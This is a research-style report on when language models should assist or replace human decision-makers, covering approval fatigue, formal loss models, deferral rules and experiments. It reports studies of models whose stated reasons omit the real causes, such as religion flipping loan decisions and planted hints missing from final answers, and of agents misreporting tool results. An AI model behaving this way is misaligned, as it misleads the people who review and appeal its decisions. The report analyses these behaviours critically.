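# When a language model decides in a person's place: conditions, accountability and the representation of conflicting interests

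## What it means for a language model to take a decision-maker's place

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to write text. People first used these models mainly to look things up and to draft, but now also use them in decisions that affect someone else. Models draft arbitration awards, recommend or issue prescriptions, and represent absent people in simulated negotiations. The arrangement is *assistance* when the model informs or recommends and a person makes the decision. It is *substitution* when the model's output takes effect as the decision and no person decides that case first. *Hybrid decision-making* is any arrangement that divides the steps of a decision, or the cases, between people and a model.

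### One prescription, five arrangements

A man who has taken the same blood-pressure tablet for two years asks his clinic for another three months' supply. Someone has to gather the facts (his dose, recent readings, a kidney test and his other medicines), weigh them, and choose whether to renew the prescription, refuse, change the dose or call him in. Someone then has to act on that choice, by sending an order to the pharmacy, and explain the outcome if he asks. If the clinic refuses and he objects, someone has to hear the appeal.

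Herbert Simon's classic account divides decision-making into three phases: intelligence (noticing the problem and collecting information), design (setting criteria and listing options) and choice. *Determinants of LLM-Assisted Decision-Making* (Eigner and Händler, 2024) describes uses for a language model in all three, from summarising documents to comparing options. Simon's account ends at the choice, but the man at the clinic also has a stake in what happens afterwards, so this report treats acting, explaining and hearing an appeal as separate steps.

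A clinician working alone does all six steps herself. If a model advises her, it gathers the facts by reading and summarising the chart, and it shares the weighing with her by suggesting an answer. Under required approval, the model does the weighing itself, picks the answer, and drafts the order and a note to the patient, but nothing reaches the pharmacy until she approves. Under later sampling, the model also acts and explains. It sends the order without waiting for her approval, and she reads perhaps one renewal in twenty at the end of the week and deals with complaints. When the model works alone, a model handles the complaints too. Pilots in Utah have begun to hand renewals to AI.

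| Arrangement | Gathering | Weighing | Choosing | Acting | Explaining | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Advice | Model | Both | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Required approval | Model | Model | Model proposes, person approves | Person | Model drafts, person signs | Person |
| Later sampling | Model | Model | Model | Model | Model | Person |
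| Model alone | Model | Model | Model | Model | Model | Model |

Formally, a model assists a person who must approve each decision, and substitutes for one who only checks a sample of decisions later. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes the difference in causal terms. When approval is required, the process cannot produce a decision without the person's contribution, whereas with a right to intervene, it runs by default and the person can divert it. Suppose a clinic that sent out no order until a reviewer approved it now sends every order out at noon unless she objects. Her screen might look the same as before, but if she does nothing, the orders now go out instead of being held.

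*Prior review* checks a decision before it takes effect, and *later review* checks it afterwards. Baum and Laux point out that later review can change how the system handles future cases but not the decision under review. For example, if a model chooses a man's tablets on Monday and someone reviews the choice on Friday, he has already been taking them for four days.

A clinic can also divide the work by case. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) surveys systems in which a component called an orchestrator sends each case to either the machine or the person, and whoever receives it decides alone. Routine renewals might go to the model and unusual ones to the clinician. When the model hands over a case in this way, it is called *deferral*. Deferral depends on recognising the unusual cases, and in these systems a machine has to do that too.

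A clinic cannot decide which arrangement to use from the model's capability alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, and defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The same model could run under any of the clinic's four arrangements that include a model.

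### When approval is only a formality

Suppose the clinician has two hours to review 300 drafted renewals, which gives her 24 seconds for each, and she approves them all as the model wrote them. The same orders would have gone out if the clinic had not required her approval, so in practice the model has replaced her. Baum and Laux would place her in the loop, because her click is causally necessary, but would not call her an overseer, because that takes preparation and a real capacity to intervene.

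*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper that draws on decades of research into automation, describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve prompt after prompt stop attending to what they approve. People also tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and more so if they see it before forming their own view. The paper also cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", which is that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets and the less fit they become to step in when it fails.

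A high approval rate does not prove that review has become a formality. If the model is right about 98 renewals in 100, a careful clinician will approve about 98 and a careless one 100, a difference of about two cases. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) identifies the same difficulty in British data protection law, which attaches safeguards to decisions that lack "meaningful human involvement" without making clear what counts as meaningful. The paper treats repeated agreement with a model, even on cases the system has flagged as uncertain, as consistent with rubber-stamping, and an agreement rate can show little more than that. To learn more, the clinic would have to reopen some approved cases or slip in a few drafts it knows to be wrong.

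*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists five remedies: auditing a sample of the cases where reviewers agreed with the model, having reviewers record a judgement before they see the model's, showing them a range instead of a single answer, requiring a written reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and keeping the workload low enough that reviewers have time to think. Most of these take up some of the time the model saved, so a clinic that adopted the model to save clinicians' time has a lasting reason to skip them.

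Advice can also turn into substitution, though less visibly. If the clinician reads only the model's summary of the chart, and the summary leaves out the kidney test, reading it carefully will not recover the result. Baum and Laux suggest checking whether the person could have formed the same judgement by independent means. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, use "AI delegation" for cases where someone uses a model's recommendation, interpretation or framing in a consequential decision with little verification, comparison or thought. They concede that nobody yet knows how common this is, because most studies record what people intend or report rather than what they do.

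The label can also make an arrangement sound weaker than it is. A clinician who checks a random one in twenty renewals, with the full chart open and the authority to halt the system, may protect patients better than one who clicks through every renewal.

### What language models change

Computers had a part in decisions like this one long before language models. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, sort the systems that governments use into five types: hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic. A hand-coded system for renewals might apply a rule such as "renew if a clinician has seen the patient within a year and the dose is unchanged". A black-box system might compute a risk score by a method that even experts cannot interpret. With either system, people must first reduce the patient's case to entries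 in fixed fields, and they must also decide what to do with any information that does not fit.

A language model reads free text, so it can notice a line in the man's message about feeling dizzy since he started a second medicine. It can answer for a combination of drugs and complaints that no programmer foresaw, write reasons in ordinary prose and, if connected to software tools, place the order itself. Earlier systems mostly took over part of the weighing or applied a choice that officials had fixed in advance. A language model can take over any of the six steps, so full substitution has become a practical option for decisions that used to need a human reader.

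The same abilities make a model harder to check. Mitchell and colleagues note that a reviewer of a risk score had one output to assess, while a reviewer of generated text has long passages that often have no single correct version. They add that an agent, a model that carries out many steps through tools, takes actions faster than anyone can read them. Agents also call tools with the wrong parameters or misreport what a tool returned. For the man at the clinic, an agent could order the wrong dose but record the right one in his notes.

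### The roles within assistance

"Advice" covers many kinds of work. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviews 113 papers from 2023 to 2025 and derives 17 recurring roles, which it calls archetypes. Most of these roles fit one of the steps above fairly well. The review excludes autonomous systems designed to bypass human intervention, so its classification covers only assistance, not substitution.

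| Step | Roles in the classification | Examples in the renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Data processor, knowledge checker, formalizer | Turn the chart into a table; look up the dose limit |
| Weighing | Decision scaffolder, implicit reasoner, alternative perspectives, counterargument, minority opinion, second opinion, user aligner, consensus generator | List what to consider without giving an answer; argue against renewing; fit the advice to the patient's preferences |
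| Choosing | Model (a direct prediction), judge, criteria applicator, role taker | Apply the clinic's guideline; answer "as a cardiologist" |
| Explaining | Communicator, explainer | Put the result into plain language for the patient |

Chappidi and colleagues also place the roles on a scale from machine control to human control. Judges and role takers are closer to the machine end because they usually return a finished answer that a person can defer to. Data processors and implicit reasoners, which help someone think without giving a verdict, are closer to the human end. In 48 of the 113 papers, the system combined at least two roles, so a clinician may be using a tool that both predicts and persuades.

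The role a model is given affects its answers as well as the division of labour. Chappidi and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the same 100 radiology reports under different roles and asked whether each showed a blood clot in the lungs. Accuracy ranged from 87% to 95% across roles. When the model acted as a second opinion, its readings shifted depending on whether the prompt gave the doctor's view as positive or negative, which makes it a poor check on that view. The study tested one older model on only 100 reports, so the exact figures should be given little weight.

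### Stated reasons and actual causes

Many of the papers on the explainer role did not test whether the explanations were *faithful*. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it identifies all the factors that were causally important to the output and correctly describes how they combined. The standard test is to change one thing in the input, see whether the decision changes, and then check whether the stated reasons mention it.

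Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, ran this test on seven models, mostly from 2025, that screened job candidates, loan applications and university applicants. In one pair of loan applications with identical finances, adding a single sentence about the applicant's religion reversed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model justified both decisions with the same debt-to-income ratio, treating it as disqualifying in one case and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and when the decision flipped, it cited religion as a reason only 12.4% of the time. The effect is small, and a reader could not have detected it from a single decision letter.

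A model's written reasoning can also differ from what it tells the recipient. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) planted hints in multiple-choice questions for 12 models with downloadable weights. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A cruder keyword count found mentions of the hint in the reasoning in about 87.5% of cases, and in the final answer in about 28.6%. These rates depend heavily on how one scores an acknowledgement, and a planted hint is an artificial influence on an answer. The gap still matters for the clinic, because the patient would normally receive only the final answer.

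If the clinic's letter gives an overdue blood test as the reason for the refusal but something else caused it, the man can take the test, apply again and be refused again. People also give reasons that did not drive their decisions, but a model can easily be run again on the same chart with one line changed and no memory of the first reading, which is impossible with a clinician. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated such experiments on real conversations for roughly one to two dollars per investigated behaviour. They found many behaviours in reasoning models whose causes were hard to predict even from the visible reasoning. An appeal body with access to the model could therefore test whether the stated reason drove the decision.

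### Accountability and legitimacy

Bovens defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* as a relationship between an actor and a forum: the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Suppose the clinician renews the tablets despite a kidney result that should have stopped her, and the man ends up in hospital. A medical board can demand her reasons, judge them and suspend her licence. A patient also needs someone who can correct the decision, so *accountability* here means that an identifiable person or body must explain a decision, correct it when others require it, and bear its consequences.

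A model can supply text for the explanation, but it has no licence or money to lose, so someone else must be the accountable actor. Rystrøm and colleagues report that public administration scholars ask whether this should be the official who relied on the output, the agency that deployed the system or the vendor that built it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) focuses mainly on whether the person subject to a decision can still understand, question and reshape it. A clinician's good judgement does not guarantee this.

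*Legitimacy* has two senses. A decision-maker has normative legitimacy if it has a right to decide. A licensed clinician has that right over the man's prescription, but a well-read neighbour does not, even if the neighbour would give the same answer. A decision-maker has perceived legitimacy if those affected believe it has the right to decide. Patients who accept a renewal because they assume a doctor signed it grant perceived legitimacy to whatever produced it, though they may be mistaken. An authorised model that patients refuse to accept would have normative legitimacy but lack perceived legitimacy.

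### Three questions

The renewal raises three questions that recur in much larger decisions. The first is when a model should replace the person rather than only assist, which depends on how well each performs alone, how well they perform together and how serious an error would be. The second is who answers for the result once the model has taken over steps from the person. The third is whose aims count. The man wants his tablets without a visit, the clinician wants to catch the rare patient whose kidneys are failing, and the insurer would like a cheaper drug. A model that weighs the facts on its own applies some ranking of these aims, even if nobody chose it.

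The evidence on these questions comes from formal models, controlled comparisons of people and machines, records of deployed systems, court rulings and statutes, normative arguments, opinion experiments, simulated panels of stakeholders, and tests of agents against the people they represent. Some of it predates language models, and a result about a risk score may not apply to a system that reads, writes and acts. Researchers often overlook this. Rystrøm and colleagues sampled recent, highly cited papers on AI in government and found that 41% drew conclusions more general than the system they had studied could support.

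## Formal models of when to assist, when to replace and when to leave the person alone

A clinic could find the best arrangement for its renewals by trying each one in turn, but its patients would suffer from the bad ones. Researchers have instead built formal models of the choice, in which they specify what the person and the machine each know, how the person combines the two and how serious an error is. They then calculate which arrangement has the lowest expected loss. Giving a good clinician a good language model sometimes does harm in practice, and a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI do worse on average than the better of the two alone.

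### What a second source is worth

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, explain how this can happen. They start from a *loss function*, a rule that puts a cost on each decision given the true state of the world. Renewing tablets that are damaging a man's kidneys costs a lot, and calling in a healthy man costs a little. Let L₀ be the lowest expected loss anyone can reach without information about the case, by making the same choice every time. The value of a signal S is the most that S can reduce this loss:

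v(S) = L₀ − (lowest expected loss when using S)

The signal can be the person's own information H, the model's output A, or both together. A benchmark score measures something close to v(A). A clinic that wants to assist its clinician needs the *marginal value*, which is what A adds for someone who already has H:

v(A|H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

A model's value on its own and its marginal value to a person can differ in either direction. A model that reads the same X-ray as the radiologist may be very accurate and still add almost nothing. Amin and colleagues also give an example in which the marginal value is larger. One patient in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and a model, working from separate evidence, each catch 70% of the sick and wrongly flag 1% of the healthy. If only one of them is consulted, a flag means a 6.5% chance of disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both are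 consulted and both flag the patient, the chance is 83.1%.

The marginal value is never negative, because someone who uses information perfectly can ignore a useless signal. People do not use information perfectly, so Amin and colleagues add a *behavioural penalty*: the expected gap between the decision that a perfect reasoner would make from H and A and the decision that the person actually makes. For squared error and a family of similar loss functions, they prove that

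(loss of person alone) − (loss of person with model) = v(A|H) − behavioural penalty

A model therefore makes a person worse whenever the penalty is larger than the marginal value.

### Overlap and double-counting

The size of the penalty depends on the mistake people make. Amin and colleagues study *correlation neglect*, treating two opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. Suppose the clinician has read the kidney test, and a model given the same result agrees with her. If she treats this agreement as independent confirmation, she counts the test twice.

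In their formal model, the task is to estimate a number, and the person and the machine each average some of the sources in a common pool. *Information overlap*, written λ, is the share of the machine's sources that the person already has. Precision is one divided by the error variance, so more precise information has a higher value. Let p be the precision of what everyone knows before looking at the case, h the precision of the person's own sources and a that of the model's, and let T = p + h + a. A person who neglects the overlap then has an expected squared error of

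1/T + 2λa/T²

The 1/T is the error she would have if all the sources really were separate, and the rest is the price of the overlap. The person alone has an error of 1/(p + h), and the model alone has 1/(p + a). Comparing the three gives exact thresholds:

- The pair beats the person alone when a > (p + h)(2λ − 1). With overlap below one half, the right-hand side is negative, so even a weak model helps.
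- The model alone beats the pair when a > [h − 2λp + √((h − 2λp)² + 8λh(p + h))] / 4λ.
- The pair can beat both of them, which is *complementarity*, only if λ < 1/2 + h/(2(p + h)).

### An illustration with blood-pressure readings

These numbers are invented to show how the thresholds work. The clinic wants to estimate the man's usual blood pressure. Each reading is an independent source with an error variance of 1, and nobody has prior information, so p = 0. The clinician has seen four readings, whose average has an error variance of 0.25.

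Suppose a model averages six readings and a person averages four, three of which the model also used. If the readings have independent errors with variance 1, the model's average has an error variance of 1/6, or 0.167. If the person combines the two averages as though they came from ten separate readings, each of the three shared readings gets a weight of 2/10 and each of the other four gets 1/10. The error variance is then 3 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.16, so the combined estimate is slightly more accurate than the model's alone, even though it double-counts the shared readings. Counting each of the seven distinct readings once would reduce the variance to 0.143.

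| Readings the model has | Of these, shared | Person alone | Model alone | Pair, no double-counting | Pair, double-counting | Best in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.278 | Person alone |
| 6 | 3 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.143 | 0.160 | Pair |
| 8 | 4 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.139 | Model alone |

A model that has only two of her own four readings gives her no new information, but it leads her to give those two extra weight, and her error rises to 0.278. With overlap held at one half, a model with eight readings has all four of hers, so she can only distort its answer. The switch to the model alone comes earlier, at about 6.5 readings. Between 6.5 and 8, she still has information the model lacks, but double-counting the shared readings adds more error than that information removes.

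### Three patterns as models improve

Amin and colleagues find three patterns, depending on how much the model's information overlaps with the person's. The table applies their formulas to the case where prior knowledge and the person's own information each have a precision of 1.

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Pair is best | Model alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.45) | Never | Model precision below 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
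| Intermediate (0.67) | Below 0.68 | From 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| High (0.85) | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

When overlap is low, the model helps from the start and eventually does better without the person. At intermediate overlap, a weak model does harm, and the clinic should withhold it until it improves. Assistance then helps, but only over a narrow range. At high overlap, assistance never helps, and the clinic should go straight from the person alone to the model alone once the model is better. This last pattern requires some prior knowledge (p above zero), so it cannot occur in the blood-pressure illustration.

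In all three patterns, the model alone eventually performs best. As a model gathers more sources, it covers more of what the person knows, so she has less to add, but she still weighs her own view as an independent opinion. A perfect reasoner would notice the overlap and discount it, so she would never do worse than the model. The result therefore depends on models improving while people's use of them does not. Amin and colleagues conclude that training people to recognise shared evidence, or showing what is new in a model's answer separately from what the user already knows, would postpone the point at which the model performs best alone.

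They call automation "ultimately unavoidable" on these assumptions, but their set-up allows an exception because it separates the sources the model can access from those it can't. Suppose the six readings in the illustration are all the readings on file, and the clinician took her fourth reading herself and never wrote it down. However good the model becomes, it has only six readings, so its error can't fall below 0.167, while the pair's error is 0.160. If she enters her reading in the chart, the model has seven readings and its error falls to 0.143, while the pair's falls only to 0.157. Better record-keeping alone would then be enough to favour replacing her.

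### Do people really double-count?

The same six researchers later extended the framework to yes-or-no decisions in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). They added a second behavioural quantity, trust, which is the weight a person gives the model relative to the weight a perfect reasoner would give it. They tested the extended framework by fitting it to data from ChatBench, an experiment in which crowd workers answered multiple-choice questions, saw a model's response and then answered again. The models were GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both from 2024.

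The workers erred mainly by underusing the model, giving it about 0.285 of the ideal weight. The data were inconsistent with the assumption that they ignored overlap completely, but were not enough to determine how much of it they noticed. Overlap was small, at about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. According to the formulas, someone who trusts a model fully and neglects overlap is at risk of harm once overlap passes 50%. At the level of trust these workers showed, the threshold is about 86%, far above the overlap measured for either model.

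The pair could still be less accurate than the model alone. Workers with GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, against 88.4% for GPT-4o alone. With Llama, the pair scored 79.5% and the model 78.7%, a difference that chance could explain. The experiment is therefore consistent with Amin and colleagues' conclusion about strong models, although their mechanism was probably not the main cause. Giving a strong model too little weight also makes the pair less accurate than the model alone, and Kong and colleagues' formulas show that if trust is below one half, this eventually happens even with no overlap.

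Raising trust does not always help. When Kong and colleagues simulated workers who followed whichever answer was more likely to be right, accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points with GPT-4o but fell by 1.4 with Llama. The simulation used only the workers' stated confidence and the model's average accuracy on each question, whereas the real workers could read Llama's reasoning and reject bad answers. The data also cast doubt on Amin and colleagues' claim that overlap is a fairly stable property of a field of work. The two models overlapped with people to different degrees on the same kinds of question, and overlap ranged from about 20% in mathematics to almost nothing in moral reasoning. A clinic that wanted to use the thresholds would have to measure overlap for its own staff and model.

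### Sending each case to one or the other

Unlike the arrangements above, which apply the same method to every case, deferral divides cases between the person and the model. Its basic rule is to send each case to whichever has the lower expected loss on it. When all errors are equally bad, this means the model defers if the person is more likely to be right than the model's best answer is, as *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) states. An older version, which *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) traces to C. K. Chow's work in 1970, sends a case to the person only if the model's expected loss is higher than the person's by more than a set amount.

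Applying the rule requires an estimate of the person's reliability on each kind of case. That reliability can change as she tires or loses practice, so *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) makes the choice depend on the time as well as the case. The problem is harder when the person uses information the system lacks. A doctor who has treated a patient for years, for example, may know that he under-reports his symptoms. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the router, the component that assigns cases, must be accurate enough to identify where each party is better, and that this is impossible when the person's advantage comes from facts hidden from the system. The more an expert's value depends on such facts, the less able an automatic router is to tell when to call on her.

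### What a review costs

A person's time is not free, and errors rarely cost the same. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, build both facts into the rule and test it on a program that predicts when the Columbia River will be warm enough to endanger salmon. They set the cost of one expert review at 1, a false alarm at 3 and a missed warm day at 100. These figures are assumptions, but they show how the rule works. A case should go to review when

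(chance the model is wrong) × (cost of that error) > (cost of review) + (expected cost of the reviewer's own errors)

If the reviewer is perfect, a prediction of "safe" needs review once its chance of being wrong exceeds 1 in 100, while a prediction of "dangerous" needs review only once that chance exceeds 1 in 3. By the same reasoning, a clinic should review a model's decision to renew at a much lower chance of error than its decision to call the patient in.

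Reviewers also make mistakes, and Yu and colleagues show that review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on the cases she receives. For the river, the break-even accuracy was about 93%, which is hard for a tired expert to reach. A clinician who is better than the model on average could still lower accuracy if the clinic sends her cases on which the model is more accurate than she is.

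More elaborate ways of spotting doubtful cases did not reliably help. Yu and colleagues trained an estimator on six kinds of warning sign, and it ranked the program's likely errors slightly better than the program's own confidence did. But the estimator led to a higher loss, 0.567 per day against 0.416 for the simple confidence rule, partly because it sent 44% of days to review instead of 31%. When they moved the program to ten other river stations, its check for unfamiliar conditions flagged all the days as unfamiliar. This is safe if experts have unlimited time and never err, but it leaves the program with no cases to decide.

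Most organisations have a fixed number of hours for review and must choose which cases to spend them on. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) recommends sending people the cases to which the model assigns a probability closest to 50%. This is right if the probabilities are accurate, reviewers make no mistakes and all errors are equally bad. It fails in the river example, where a wrong "safe" prediction is much worse than a wrong "dangerous" one. Reviewing a "dangerous" prediction with a 50% chance of error saves 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, while reviewing a "safe" prediction with a 10% chance of error saves 0.1 × 100 − 1 = 9. Yu and colleagues show that the best policy ranks cases by this expected saving. Since the most valuable reviews come first, each additional hour of review is worth less than the one before.

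The same question arises across tasks when an organisation uses AI for many kinds of work and can check only some of it. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) studies surveys in which a language model predicts people's answers and a limited number of real respondents correct it. The paper starts from a 1930s rule that the number of human checks on a task should be proportional to the square root of its importance times its remaining uncertainty divided by the cost of a check. Across 68 survey questions, the uncertainty left after using the model's prediction varied tenfold, so the hardest question should get about three times as many respondents as the easiest.

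Nobody knows these uncertainties in advance, so Ye and colleagues' method estimates them as the human answers arrive. It matched the accuracy of an equal split with up to 22.7% fewer human answers in simulations, but only 4.5% fewer in the real survey. An equal split may be good enough unless tasks also differ a lot in importance or cost.

All these rules treat the burden of a review as fixed, but it grows when reviewers are busy, since each minute spent on one draft delays the others in the queue. *Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewers who decide which drafts to read. As the queue grows, they need stronger warning signs before they open a draft, so more drafts go through unread. A clinic that adopts a faster model without hiring more reviewers may therefore weaken its safety check unintentionally.

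### What delegation does to effort

The deferral rules also treat the person's accuracy as fixed, although it depends on how hard she tries. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) considers a person who knows exactly how accurate she and the model are. She will still accept the model's advice when her own answer would be only slightly better, because the improvement is not worth the effort. As a remedy, the paper proposes a bonus for decisions that people reach independently.

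*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses how much work to hand over to an AI and how carefully to check it. In one set of example values, success is worth 8 to her and failure is worth −6. She gets 75% of tasks right and the AI gets 65%. Suppose the effort of doing a task herself is worth −2 to her and she cannot spot the AI's mistakes. Doing the work herself is then worth 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 2 = 2.5. Handing it over is worth 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1, so she hands over everything and the success rate falls by ten points. If the AI were right only 60% of the time, handing over would be worth 2.4 and she would keep the work. An AI that is five points more accurate thus leads to worse results, even though the worker has no bias or misunderstanding.

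She also does best by delegating everything or nothing, because her benefit rises or falls in proportion to the share she hands over. A small change in the AI's accuracy or in her own skill can therefore move her from one to the other. Workers who are good at finding errors do much better, since they can delegate and still catch the failures. Huang and colleagues conclude that skill at checking matters more than skill at the task once AI is available. A clinic that hired its staff for their skill at the task may therefore have selected for the less important skill.

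*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) analyses how an organisation chooses whether an employee or an AI should make a decision. In the model, the AI's choices may fit the organisation's aims more closely than the employee's, but the employee has less reason to investigate the options if the AI will decide. An organisation that needs the employee to investigate is therefore more likely to leave the decision to her, and may even prefer a less reliable AI so that her effort still matters.

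*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) measured how people respond to AI predictions in a fact-checking experiment. People put in less effort when they saw a confident prediction, and they gave predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. The best policy for that task let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the rest, along with the AI's prediction. Almost all of the gain came from the automated cases rather than from showing people the prediction. This favours dividing cases between the AI and people over having the AI advise on all of them, at least for tasks where the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

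### Designing a delegate for a person with partial information

Sometimes the person decides which cases to hand to the agent. A traveller deciding whether to let a booking agent buy her ticket knows her own plans but not the state of the market, while the agent knows the market but not all of her plans. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) examines how a designer should build the agent when each side has some cases it cannot tell apart.

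They work through a small example with 16 equally likely situations, arranged in a four-by-four grid. The person can see the row and the machine can see the column. The correct action in each cell is a number, and the loss is the squared distance between that number and the action taken.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
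| Row 3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Row 4 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

In row 3 the person knows the answer is 40, so she makes no error. In the other rows her best guess is the row's average, 12, with an expected loss of 272. An ordinary designer would have the machine answer with the average of each column. The person would then delegate in rows 1, 2 and 4, and the team's average loss would be 54.5.

But the machine never handles row 3, so the 40s in that row should not influence its answers. If the designer averages each column over rows 1, 2 and 4 only, the team's loss falls to about 5.3. When the redesigned machine handles all 16 situations alone, its average loss is about 268, compared with 202 for the ordinary machine, so a buyer who compared the two on a standard benchmark would choose the wrong one.

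Greenwood and colleagues show that the designer's problem is to choose which of the person's categories the machine should serve and which it should give up. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time, although faster methods exist when either the person or the machine has only a few facts that the other lacks. Companies usually release a product, see where people use it and retrain it for those uses. Each round improves the combined performance of person and machine, but the process can settle on a design quite different from the best one, because the first version influences where people try it. In simulations with simple tasks, the resulting loss was often small. A vendor that designs for the widest possible use can do much worse, because it may weaken the machine's performance where people need it so that they will also use it for cases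 they handle well themselves.

### Conditions for replacement

The formal models compare losses, but an organisation must also establish that a machine can do the job. In *The Last Human Gate*, Canale (2026) sets three conditions for letting a machine take over a review that companies carry out before they buy or build software, such as a security or legal check.

First, the system must have access to the *information* the decision depends on, or permission to ask for it. If two cases look identical in the available files but require different answers, no human or machine reviewer can be sure of getting both right. Canale constructed such a pair, in which all 26 text documents matched and only a separate data file showed that a supplier had not passed its checks. The clinician's unrecorded reading poses the same problem for a model that works from the chart.

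*Validity* requires evidence that results are acceptable across the whole range of cases, including the difficult ones. Canale tested three language models on 300 invented projects, each requiring several reviews. The best model got 95% of individual reviews right, but got every review right in only 77% of projects. A conventional program that applied the written rules to the same structured facts made no mistakes in 1,700 reviews. Where the rules are explicit and the facts are already structured, a language model may be the wrong replacement for a person.

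*Authority* means that someone entitled to delegate the decision has done so, and that the system stays within the limits of that delegation. Because software can block unauthorised actions, a record without violations does not show that the model would have respected those limits unaided. This condition corresponds to normative legitimacy, and greater accuracy cannot satisfy it.

Meeting all three does not guarantee that anyone saves time. Canale subtracts every remaining hour of human work from the saving, including exceptions, routine checks, corrections and upkeep. If people keep 20% of the cases and those cases used to take twice as long as the average, they keep 40% of the work. If each of those cases now takes 50% longer, because someone must first work out what the machine did, the figure rises to 60%. Checking the machine's cases, at a tenth of the time they used to take, brings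 it to 66%, so the organisation saves 34% of the labour when the machine handles 80% of the cases.

Canale also works through a larger hypothetical example that begins with the equivalent of 140 full-time staff and sends about 23% of cases to people. Afterwards, the work requires between 44 and 169 staff, depending on how long exceptions, checks and upkeep take. The example shows that the share of cases a system handles is not enough to determine whether it saves work.

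### An agreed loss and a right answer

All of these methods need a loss function that the people involved accept. Yu and colleagues could calculate when to review a prediction because they had decided that missing a warm day was 100 times as bad as using an expert's time. If they had set the ratio at 20, the threshold for reviewing a "safe" prediction would have risen from 1% to 5%, and many more decisions would have gone unchecked. A patient and an insurer could easily differ by that much over a missed kidney problem, and better estimates of accuracy cannot settle a disagreement over the loss function itself. The formulas also include only the losses from wrong outcomes. If the man values an explanation or the chance to speak to someone, a designer has to add that to the loss, and there is no obvious figure to use.

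The methods also need a right answer that somebody can measure. A gauge recorded the river's temperature, and ChatBench had an answer key. A prescription decision is harder to check, because if the clinic refuses the renewal, nobody finds out whether the tablets would have harmed the patient. An arbitral award has no such measure. Researchers can compare a model's award with those of experienced arbitrators, but this measures agreement, and an arbitrator who departs from her colleagues may be right. Without a standard of correctness, nobody can estimate how accurate the person and the model are or how far their information overlaps, and the thresholds can't be applied without these estimates. Canale's framework requires the owner of a policy to resolve any dispute about what it demands before engineers build the system. A company may be able to do this for its purchasing review in one meeting,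 but what the rules demand is often the question an arbitration has to settle.

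## Experiments comparing people, models and the two together

When a task has a known answer, researchers can compare the arrangements. The most useful design has three arms: people decide a set of cases alone, the model decides the same cases alone, and people decide them with the model's help. The researchers then score all three against an independent standard, such as a laboratory result or an event that has since occurred. The clinic could do this with 200 old renewals on which a panel of specialists has agreed. One group of clinicians would decide them without the model, another group would decide them with its help, and the model would decide them alone.

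### What a missing arm hides

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people who saw the AI's prediction 69%. People with the AI's help were therefore 14 points more accurate than people alone, but 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. Without a test of the AI alone, the experiment would have shown only the 14-point gain, which would seem to support giving people AI assistance.

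The same researchers asked people to classify photographs of birds. People scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which again scored 73% by itself. So people working with the AI did best on the birds, while the AI alone did best on the hotel reviews. Comparing only people with and without the AI would make the hotel reviews seem the better use of assistance, because the AI raised people's scores by 14 points there and by 9 on the birds.

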